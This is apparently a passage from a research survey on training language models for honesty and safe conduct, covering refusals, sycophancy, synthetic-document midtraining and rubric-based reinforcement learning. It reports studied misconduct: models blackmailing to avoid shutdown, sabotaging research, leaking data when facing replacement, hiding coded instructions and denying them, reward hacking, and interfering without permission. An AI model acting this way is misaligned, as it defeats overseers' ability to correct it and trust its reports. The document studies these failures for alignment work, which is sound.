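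How well refusal training generalizes also depends on the kind of answer the model invents. Some invented answers have no connection to anything the model has learned about the subject. Others draw on real associations, as when a model gives the city where a politician made a career as the politician's birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training models to refuse questions that had produced one kind or the other. Training on the unconnected kind generalized well to new questions of the same kind, and a LLaMA model refused 82% of them. Training on the kind that draws on real associations generalized poorly, apparently because these cases have no common pattern in the model's internal activity. This is discouraging because mistakes that resemble the truth may be the hardest for users to notice.

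A model can learn to admit ignorance only when instructed to, just as it can learn to refuse whenever it sees an alarming word. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. Without that instruction at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The researchers recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a deployed model. A team that always tests with the instruction present could easily miss this failure.

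*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a much wider range of questions that a model should not answer outright, including ones with false premises or missing information. The leading models did almost perfectly on one dataset but almost never abstained on another, and larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Good performance on questions nobody can answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain when a medical question leaves out an important detail.

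Training for reasoning made the problem worse. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that it reduced abstention on that benchmark by 24%. The drop came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the reward calculation above suggests why. If training rewards correct answers and treats an admission of ignorance like any other failure, guessing can raise the model's reward but can't lower it.

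### Teaching a model to contradict a mistaken user

Sycophancy is agreement with a user against the evidence. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, studied it in Google's PaLM models with 8 to 540 billion parameters. All but the smallest model rejected clearly false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time when the user gave no opinion. The models tended to agree with the sums when the user claimed to agree with them.

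The researchers made training examples from 17 public datasets for language tasks. They turned each labeled item into a true or false claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with it. If the four combinations of true or false claims and agreeing or disagreeing users are equally common, a model that always repeats the user's opinion is right half the time, and so is one that always contradicts the user. To do better, a model must judge the claim itself. If every user in the data were wrong, a model could fit the data perfectly by always contradicting the user, and it might then reject true statements, as Tülu 3 did.

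A model can't learn this lesson from claims it can't judge, because it can do no better than chance on them. Wei and colleagues therefore took 100,000 examples, removed the users' opinions, and asked each model about the claims alone. They discarded the examples that the model got wrong, so each model had its own training set. The 62-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly accurate on the sums with this filter, but behaved erratically without it.

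The filter did not help the smallest model, which learned to agree with every incorrect sum. This model may have been guessing on most of the claims. A model that guesses between "agree" and "disagree" is right half the time, so half of the claims it can't judge would pass the filter.

The training data contained no mathematics, so the models' success on the sums is evidence that the training generalized to a distant topic. The models also became 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to repeat a user's views on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that had no correct answer. The format changed less than the topic, since both the training data and the tests asked the model to choose between lettered options.

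Wei and colleagues also varied the share of new examples in the training mix, with ordinary instruction data as the rest. In the larger models, a 16% share was enough to change behavior on the sums substantially, and higher shares added little. On opinion questions, sycophancy kept falling as the share rose, with the biggest improvements between 66% and 100%. But removing all the ordinary data damaged performance on the sums. The researchers settled on five new examples for every ordinary one, a share of 83%.

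The sums may have needed less training because the model already knew their answers, as it did for the training claims. So the share a team needs can depend on how far it wants the norm to generalize. These percentages don't convert directly into numbers of examples, though. With a fixed number of training steps, training at 83% also includes about five times as many of the new examples as training at 16%. Most of the change on the sums came within 500 steps.

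*Consistency training*

More recent work avoids the need to filter for known answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked a model a plain question and saved its response. They then added to the question a user's preference for a wrong answer, and trained the model to give the saved response. Because the target is the model's own answer without the pressure, this training can't teach it to claim knowledge it lacks, but it also can't correct an answer that was wrong to begin with.

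Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from three datasets and tested them on exam questions from a fourth. The models resisted wrong suggestions more often, without losing accuracy on questions without such suggestions. Training on responses that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the same purpose gave worse results in every model, except for a tie on sycophancy in the smallest. This is further evidence that honesty examples written for one model may not suit another.

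They also tried matching the model's internal activity instead of its responses. This method minimizes the average squared difference between the activity with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, measured over the text that both versions share. It reduced sycophancy about as well as matching responses did, raising the rate at which Gemma 2 2B resisted wrong suggestions from 49% to 64%.

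The users' suggestions in the test were always wrong, so a model that had learned to avoid whatever the user suggested would also have scored well. A team using this method should add users who are right, as Wei and colleagues did, and users who supply information that ought to change the answer.

The researchers saw a similar side effect when they applied the method to disguised harmful requests. Training on about 1,000 pairs cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance with harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, but the model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The researchers had deliberately left such harmless requests out of the training data to compare the methods in isolation.

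### Honesty training on models that conceal what they know

A model can also hide information it has. Researchers often study this with model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, compares honesty techniques on a varied set of dishonest models. Simple methods did best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest responses from 27% to 65% across five test settings.

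*Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li, 2026) gives a reason to doubt part of that gain. Basani, Tan and Li trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to follow coded instructions hidden in a prompt and to deny doing so, much like some of the models in Anthropic's comparison. The model followed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted to doing so less than 1% of the time.

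They then fine-tuned it on conversations in which an assistant admits its factual errors and stands by its correct answers. Admissions rose to 59%, but the model now followed only 8% of the hidden instructions. It also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction, and in 52% of them with 4,000 of Anthropic's general honesty examples. Most of the confessions were therefore false, and counting only confessions would have suggested a large improvement in honesty.

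Basani and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. With just 500 examples, the rate at which models followed hidden instructions fell from 82% to about 8%. Almost any further training removed the planted habit, so such models are a poor guide to how much honesty data a developer needs. The 27% to 65% result may still reflect real honesty in the other settings, but the comparison does not show whether the models with hidden instructions still followed them.

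In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, instead of using models with planted flaws. These models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the relevant knowledge. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate questions on 12 sensitive topics, chose 90 that tended to draw inaccurate answers, and compiled more than 1,500 facts that truthful answers could mention.

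Two Qwen3 models were fine-tuned on general honesty data unrelated to these topics. In some examples the assistant answered honestly despite an instruction to deceive, and in others it admitted to an earlier deception. Over ten responses to each question, the share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The training data did not contain these facts, so the model must have learned them before this fine-tuning.

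This is the strongest evidence that honesty can generalize to unrelated topics, but honesty may not explain the whole gain. Training on Alpaca also made the answers more truthful, possibly by weakening the censorship, though the honesty data worked better. When the researchers kept Alpaca's questions but replaced the answers with ones from DeepSeek, another censored model, honesty fell. The source of the responses can therefore matter even when the questions are unrelated to honesty.

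### Which kinds of honesty carry over

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a more negative result from an experiment that used false answers as a control. Models were trained on reasoning that ended in either true or false answers, then tested on unrelated material, including censored topics. The training changed their answers about censored topics in the same way whether the answers in the data were true or false. If lying and telling the truth were opposite ends of one general trait, the two kinds of training should have pushed the models in opposite directions.

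Some of the disagreement may come from what the test models believe. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. If the training has replaced that belief, later honesty training can't reveal it. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, argue that many deliberately dishonest models are not lying in this sense. For most of the seven families of such models they surveyed, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

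The evidence is more encouraging for confessions made in a separate part of the output. *Split Personality Training* adds to a model an "honest persona" that reviews the main responses without influencing them. In a model trained to cheat on tasks and conceal it, the persona detected cheating with up to 96% accuracy, and it also detected kinds of misconduct that its training had not covered. However, this method trains the model to report dishonesty, and the main responses may be no more honest than before.

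Work on lie detection also suggests that dishonesty comes in distinct kinds. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, detectors trained on some types of lie did barely better on the remaining types than models that were only told to look for lies. This evidence is indirect, because detecting a lie is a different task from not telling one, but it gives the team a reason to test separately whether a model admits ignorance, resists a mistaken user and discloses hidden information.

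### How much honesty data

Few experiments vary the share of honesty examples. Wei and colleagues' comparison is one of the clearest, but it covers only one kind of honesty in models from 2022. Developers often have to use their judgment to decide how many examples to include. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for instance, used 100 examples from most of its sources and 1,000 from a set of unanswerable mathematics problems, because the researchers thought these problems taught the norm more directly.

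*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) says that how individual training examples shape abstention is underexplored. It traces abstention to particular examples and compares deleting them, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses. These changes can have different effects even when applied to the same examples. Deleting an invented answer stops the model from training on it, while replacing it with "I don't know" also gives the model an example of abstaining.

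The team could use rewriting to run the missing experiment on its own mix. If its model can't answer 1,500 of the questions in the ordinary data, the team could replace none, 500 or all of those answers with admissions of ignorance. The number of examples and the questions would stay the same, so only the share of admissions would change. The team would then test each model, without instructing it to admit ignorance, on new questions that the original model could answer and new ones it could not.

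## Training on reasons and descriptions instead of more demonstrations

No set of examples can cover every situation, but a person who knows why a rule exists can often apply it to new cases. If language models can do the same, a small amount of data explaining a norm might replace a much larger number of examples that only demonstrate it.

Developers can supply the explanation in two main ways. They can put it in the example conversations, as Si and colleagues did with refusals, or they can use synthetic document training, which trains the model on machine-written articles, stories or essays about how an AI behaves and why. These documents look like ordinary pretraining text, with no user or assistant turns. Researchers often call this stage midtraining when it comes after most of pretraining but before fine-tuning on conversations.

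Anthropic tried both methods on its Claude models, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compare their effects.

### A model that was safer in chat than with tools

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own, sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues measured this behavior with three tests. In the blackmail test, the model has access to a company's email and a goal such as serving American interests. It reads that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The other two tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. The misconduct rate is the percentage of runs in which the model takes the harmful action.

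The researchers considered three explanations for the behavior: Anthropic's training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have been a side effect of training in other skills, or the safety data might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was the main cause. The vast majority of the safety data was chats without tools, which had been enough when people used the models mainly for chat. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story would.

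Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in the research sabotage test when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, because safety training may have tied good conduct to the Claude character. The researchers point out that misconduct fell during later reinforcement learning, even in a model without special preparation, which is evidence that training had not rewarded misconduct. It is weaker evidence about side effects of other training, because this run used tasks that target harmlessness.

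### When good examples had little effect

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fill the gap with demonstrations. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these and on several other datasets. The rates below are averages over the three tests.

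| Training data | Size | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good conduct | 30M tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | 29M tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3M tokens | about 1% |

The first set of demonstrations had little effect, even though it closely matched the tests in topic, format and setting and therefore required little generalization.

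To get better responses, the researchers added instructions to the prompts while generating the data and removed them before training. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. In both datasets the assistant resisted the temptation, but in the second it spent more of the response on its ethical obligations. The results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference.

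The reasons may not account for all of the improvement, however. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in most of these scenarios. If the first set of responses resembled what it would have written anyway, each example would have produced only a small update. The additional instructions made the responses more thoughtful but also less like what the model would have written, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

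### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces a dilemma. The user describes a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant advises them. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, explains why the people responsible for the grid should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

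Claude produced the data in six steps, based on its constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave:

1. It divided the constitution into small sections.
2. For each section, it invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafted the user's message.
4. It reviewed the message and improved it.
5. It wrote a response under instructions that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
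6. It reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit that section better.

Leaving out step 4 raised the misconduct rate to only 2%, which was within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, close to the rate without any training. Three million tokens of advice were therefore not enough on their own. But the rewriting could change the assistant's recommendations as well as its explanations, so this comparison is better evidence that careful responses help than that reasons alone do.

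These reasons appeared in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate chain of thought. The method therefore does not depend on training that chain of thought.

Training on the advice data also led to less misbehavior overall on a broader automated audit than training on about 30M or 85M tokens of dilemmas like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released, showed a similar pattern. It was trained on dilemmas like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore hide a failure to generalize.

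For the team with 20,000 ordinary examples, 3M tokens would be a sizable addition. If each conversation had about 1,000 tokens, that would be 3,000 conversations, six times the team's 500 refusals.

### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned, on synthetic documents. In an early experiment, they trained on 14M tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, then on general chat data. Misconduct fell significantly, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other behaviors tested.

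They then built a larger collection of documents about the constitution itself. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It wrote several documents for each subtype, and new instances of Claude revised and scored them. The best mixture of constitution documents and positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When they tested different amounts of data, the rate was still falling at 350M tokens.

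The documents contain far more text than the 3M tokens of advice. The two results are hard to compare because the advice experiment started from a finished chat model with a misconduct rate of 22% across three tests. Even so, the advantage of documents seems to be more that a machine can produce them in bulk than that they reduce the amount of data needed.

Kutasov and colleagues turned documents into chats by presenting each one as the answer to a user's question. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer details than models trained on the chats. Their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about behavior. The researchers suspect that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns how to use them mainly from chats.

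Experimental models that recalled the text better also blackmailed less, so they had not simply memorized it. But they had not fully adopted it, since their answers to "what does Claude think" differed from their answers to "what do you think". This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Adding about 12,000 more stories (30M tokens) in which characters set healthy boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

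*Persistence and unused tools*

To test whether the benefit would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three trained first on constitution documents, then on the same general data, careful responses to harmful requests, or conversations about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, and the versions trained on documents kept their advantage. This was a mild test of persistence, because the reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of conduct that the documents described.

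A further experiment varied the setting of the safety data. The original reinforcement learning tasks mostly had a harmful request and a short system prompt or none. The researchers added more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that the model never needed, but left the user's request unchanged. When these tasks were mixed in, misconduct fell faster, by a small but significant margin. This is evidence that variety in setting helps, although the system prompts changed along with the tools and could account for some of the effect.

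Kutasov and colleagues don't present these methods as a complete solution, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. Most of their experiments used two classes of Claude model, and other companies may get different results. Kutasov and colleagues also can't fully explain why documents work better than chats for teaching the constitution. Their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that in newly designed scenarios, several later Claude models still interfered without permission in an experiment they objected to, though they disclosed the interference.

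### Using documents to settle what examples mean

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first train a pretrained model on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a written description of how it should behave and why. They then train it on conversations that demonstrate this behavior.

The researchers first tried this on deliberately ambiguous conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American things. The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation, trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, and then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper options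 in areas such as art and transportation, while the other favored pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone, without the cheese conversations, had a weaker effect.

A simple calculation shows why more cheese examples could not have settled the matter. Let A and B be two possible values, and D the training examples. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

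If both values predict the examples equally well, the last ratio is 1 however many examples there are. The result then depends only on the first ratio, the model's initial leaning, which the documents change. But if each of ten new examples is twice as likely under B as under A, they multiply the odds in favor of B by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A neural network doesn't literally do this calculation, but it suggests that documents should have a large effect when the examples are ambiguous and a small effect when the examples contradict them.

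An independent test supports both predictions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 110 billion parameters to assign crews to trading runs. Training documents described dispatchers who either followed a charter or maximized profit. The two policies agreed in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples. When the policies later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the examples to favor profit lowered this to 13%.

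*How many demonstrations the documents save*

Li and colleagues also tested their method on agents that could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges without tools, so the agents had to generalize far beyond them to do well on the test.

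| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41M tokens. Adding the documents reduced misconduct at every number of demonstrations. Qwen2.5-32B trained on both performed about as well as it did when trained on 40 times as many demonstrations without the documents. For Qwen3-32B, the figure was about 60 times as many without a chain of thought and 10 times as many with one.

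These figures don't count the text in the documents. If 1,250 demonstrations after document training worked as well as 50,000 without it, the team would save 48,750 demonstrations but add 41M tokens of documents. Total text would fall only if demonstrations averaged more than about 840 tokens each. The documents might still be worth using if good demonstrations were hard to write.

With enough demonstrations, the documents may become unnecessary. When the demonstrations included a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B trained on the largest amounts of them came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents. Harder tests might still reveal a difference. Each point in this comparison came from a single training run, whereas the main results averaged four runs.

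*Reasons compared with more detailed rules*

Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules to test whether reasons matter more than detail. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into many smaller rules. The second and third were the same length, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

Both longer specs reduced misconduct more than the bare rules did. The explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Some of the overall improvement therefore came from describing the rules more fully, and the explanations added to it.

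*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found little benefit from adding reasons. The experiment trained gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with the same rules but different motivations, including one with no motivation at all. The models behaved much alike, and later reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules still taught them to do so. However, the researchers trained only one model on each constitution. The constitution that appealed to a value also justified its other rules by American interests, which is a narrower reason for honesty or avoiding harm than most developers would give. The result is therefore evidence that adding just any reason does little, but weaker evidence that explaining a norm well would do little.

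### Stories about other AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested more directly Anthropic's idea that models imitate the AIs they have read about. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the text about AI. They used 4,174 questions that each describe a dilemma and offer a good and a harmful action. For the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, they generated thousands of documents about AIs in situations like those in the questions, but they generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

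| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The additional documents made up about 1% of the training text. The good ones often showed an AI considering the harmful action and explaining why it rejected it. Adding them helped much more than removing existing text about AI, and the benefit extended to questions without matching documents. Those questions had the same two-option format, however, so they didn't test whether the benefit extends to new settings. A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the original rate of 45% does not show a strong preference either way.

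The benefit survived later fine-tuning and preference training, which included many safety examples. With a system prompt that included an instruction to behave well, the model trained on positive documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents late also worked. A model trained on 500M tokens of them at the end of base training made harmful choices in 15.2% of cases after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on roughly ten times as many throughout. General ability fell by two to four percentage points on average.

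OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports an experiment that tested agents and trained models to reason through reinforcement learning, neither of which Tice and colleagues did. OpenAI took a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents, about 340M tokens, and a second on the same amount of the negative ones. A third copy received neither. OpenAI then put all three through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

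As expected, the models trained on positive documents did best on the questions from Tice and colleagues, and those trained on negative documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order disappeared on more realistic tests. OpenAI used seven sets of chat tests, on topics such as deception, harmful advice and removal of human oversight. The copy trained on positive documents and the copy trained on negative ones scored about the same on five sets. The positive copy did better on the blackmail tests, and the negative copy did better on the tests of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model with no documents. In agent tasks that offered chances to break rules secretly or cheat at coding, the three models did not differ significantly on average. The positive copy did best on two individual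 tests and worst on another.

### Why the results differ

In an informal report from June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers compared training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desired traits, on chats that showed those traits, and on both. The tests ranged from resisting a user's delusions to handling email under threat of replacement. Chats brought a mild to significant improvement on every alignment test, and documents helped on most.

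| Work | Content of the documents | Training after the documents | Effect on distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, with positive stories | General chats | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | A model spec and its reasons | Demonstrations of the spec | Misconduct down to 5% and 7% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's intended traits | General chats, with or without examples of the traits | Improvement on most tests |
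| OpenAI | Fiction about good or bad AIs | Reasoning training without safety data | No consistent difference between good and bad |

OpenAI's result is consistent with the main finding of Tice and colleagues, since both found an effect on the multiple-choice questions, but they differ on how far the effect extends. OpenAI's result is also consistent with Anthropic's blackmail result, because positive documents did better on OpenAI's blackmail test too. However, it counts against the idea that positive fiction about AI improves conduct everywhere.

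The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI used about as much as Anthropic did in its larger collections, and eight times as much as Li and colleagues did. Content could matter more, since the fiction described various AIs in dilemmas, while most of the other documents described the principles of the model being trained. But Anthropic also reduced misconduct with 14M tokens of fiction about AIs in general, so fiction can work.

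Later training is another possible cause. Li and colleagues found that documents and demonstrations together had a much larger effect than either alone, and OpenAI provided no demonstrations of good conduct. Its models also went through extensive training on unrelated problems, which might have weakened what they learned from the documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage from value documents disappeared after only 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. Anthropic's harmlessness training, by contrast, encouraged the same kind of behavior as its documents.

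As a control, OpenAI also trained on documents with the opposite content, which Kutasov and colleagues do not report doing. Scores on some chat tests improved with these negative documents too, so the improvement did not depend on reading about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind might make safety issues more prominent to the model, so that it learns good conduct more easily later. This effect could also explain some of the gains in other experiments, but it can't explain the cheese experiment, in which models that differed only in their documents adopted different values.

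No experiment in these sources varies these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. A direct comparison would train OpenAI's model on the positive fiction, on documents about its own principles, or on neither, each with and without demonstrations of good conduct.

### Rules that appear only in the documents

If descriptions can replace examples, a model should follow a rule that is described in its training documents but never demonstrated in its fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues tested this with a seven-clause charter. The documents included all seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples required only five.

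The models followed the charter's five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, even without training on documents about the charter. Adding those documents raised correct use of the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Many of the documents contained worked examples of these two clauses. When the researchers replaced the documents containing examples with general descriptions of the same length, the gains shrank in both models, so part of the improvement came from the examples.

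Results were worse for an invented version of Python. As models trained on examples of four of its rules, they became less likely to use four others that they had only read about. The rules were arbitrary, such as ending each line with two semicolons, so a model couldn't work out the others from the ones demonstrated. A norm whose rules share a reason may generalize better, but it would still be risky for the team to describe a rule in documents and include no examples of it.

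Training on explanations can also produce the overgeneralization that earlier experiments found with refusals. Google DeepMind trained Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, using examples that each looked reasonable. The model began asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". The researchers suspect that documents written from a bare list of traits have a similar problem, because every document shows a trait in action. Their most successful version also explained how to weigh traits against one another and when not to follow them.

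### Knowing a norm without following it

Document training often changes how a model describes a norm before it changes how the model behaves. Google DeepMind's first document-trained models could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The researchers got no positive results for many weeks, partly because the training damaged the models' general skills. Starting from a model that had not yet been trained to chat seemed to help.

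In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a larger gap. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this. The researchers tried to get the same protection by training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 56,000 documents (about 200M tokens) that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws.

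The model came to describe reward hacking favorably and defended this view in debates. But after reinforcement learning taught it to exploit the flaws, it misbehaved more widely than a model not trained on the documents. All four of its training runs scored worse than all five runs of the other model. Interviews with the model before reinforcement learning would have led to the wrong prediction about its later behavior.

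In a second experiment, 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to a style of moral reasoning that the original model did not associate with hacking. This time, learning to hack made the model reason in that style more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations more easily than they can override old ones. They tested only one model, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked better. Still, their results suggest that a norm will be harder to teach by description if it conflicts with what a model learned in pretraining than if it only adds to it.

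## Small shares of norm training in reinforcement learning

Demonstrations and documents give the model text to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning supplies only prompts and a way of scoring the replies. The prompts determine which situations the training covers, and the scoring criteria determine which norm it teaches. Ten thousand varied prompts would teach little about honesty if the scoring criteria did not include it.

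### How prompts and criteria become training

Researchers often score open-ended responses with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. Another model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria that the response meets (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026). If three criteria have weights of 2, 1 and 1, a response that meets only the first two scores 0.75.

In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt. A response with score r then receives the advantage

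A = (r − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If every response gets the same score, the prompt teaches nothing. With pass-or-fail scoring, k responses and a probability p of passing, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model follows the norm on a prompt 50% of the time, eight responses have a 99% chance of including both some that follow it and some that don't. That chance is only 8% if the model follows the norm 1% or 99% of the time. So a prompt adds little coverage if the model almost never or almost always follows the norm on it. Rubrics with several criteria reduce this problem because they can give partial credit.

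How well the criteria work also depends on the model that applies them. The graders in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) judged whether short statements about a response were true, such as that it complied with the request or criticized the user. The smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Criteria that are too specific cause a different problem. In one experiment in *QUBRIC* (2026), two-thirds of the criteria required particular facts. The model memorized patterns of answers, and on new prompts it met criteria about prohibited behavior 30 percentage points less often.

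### OpenAI's test of a 5% share

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) is the most extensive test of a small share of norm training. It covers fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and twelve domains, such as health, law, engineering and creative writing. A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one domain, which allows 180 combinations, and each conversation had its own criteria.

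In one conversation, a user wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. This would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. The criteria reward the model for finding a less risky alternative, limiting any update to a few robots on chargers, setting conditions for stopping and reversing it, and stating the remaining risk. A model that simply obeyed or refused would not score well.

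The researchers trained one model on a mix of 5% trait conversations and 95% standard reinforcement learning data. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait model scored 0.607 on average and the baseline scored 0.406.

The trait model also did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety, health and other subjects. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant, and the other 20 results were unclear. Giving up 5% of the standard data did not measurably reduce performance, and scores on science questions and software engineering rose.

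### What the three controls rule out

*Removing health and science*

The trait model improved on nine of ten health and mental health tests, perhaps because some of its trait conversations were about health. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with a 5% share of trait conversations, none of them about health or science. Its health scores rose by similar amounts, so trait conversations about health cannot explain the gains. But the standard data may have included health questions. The experiment therefore shows that a norm can generalize to a domain with no norm examples, but not whether it can generalize to a domain missing from training altogether.

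*Using only health*

In the reverse experiment, the researchers used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health tests, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Fourteen gains and one loss were significant. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is the opposite of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in many other areas.

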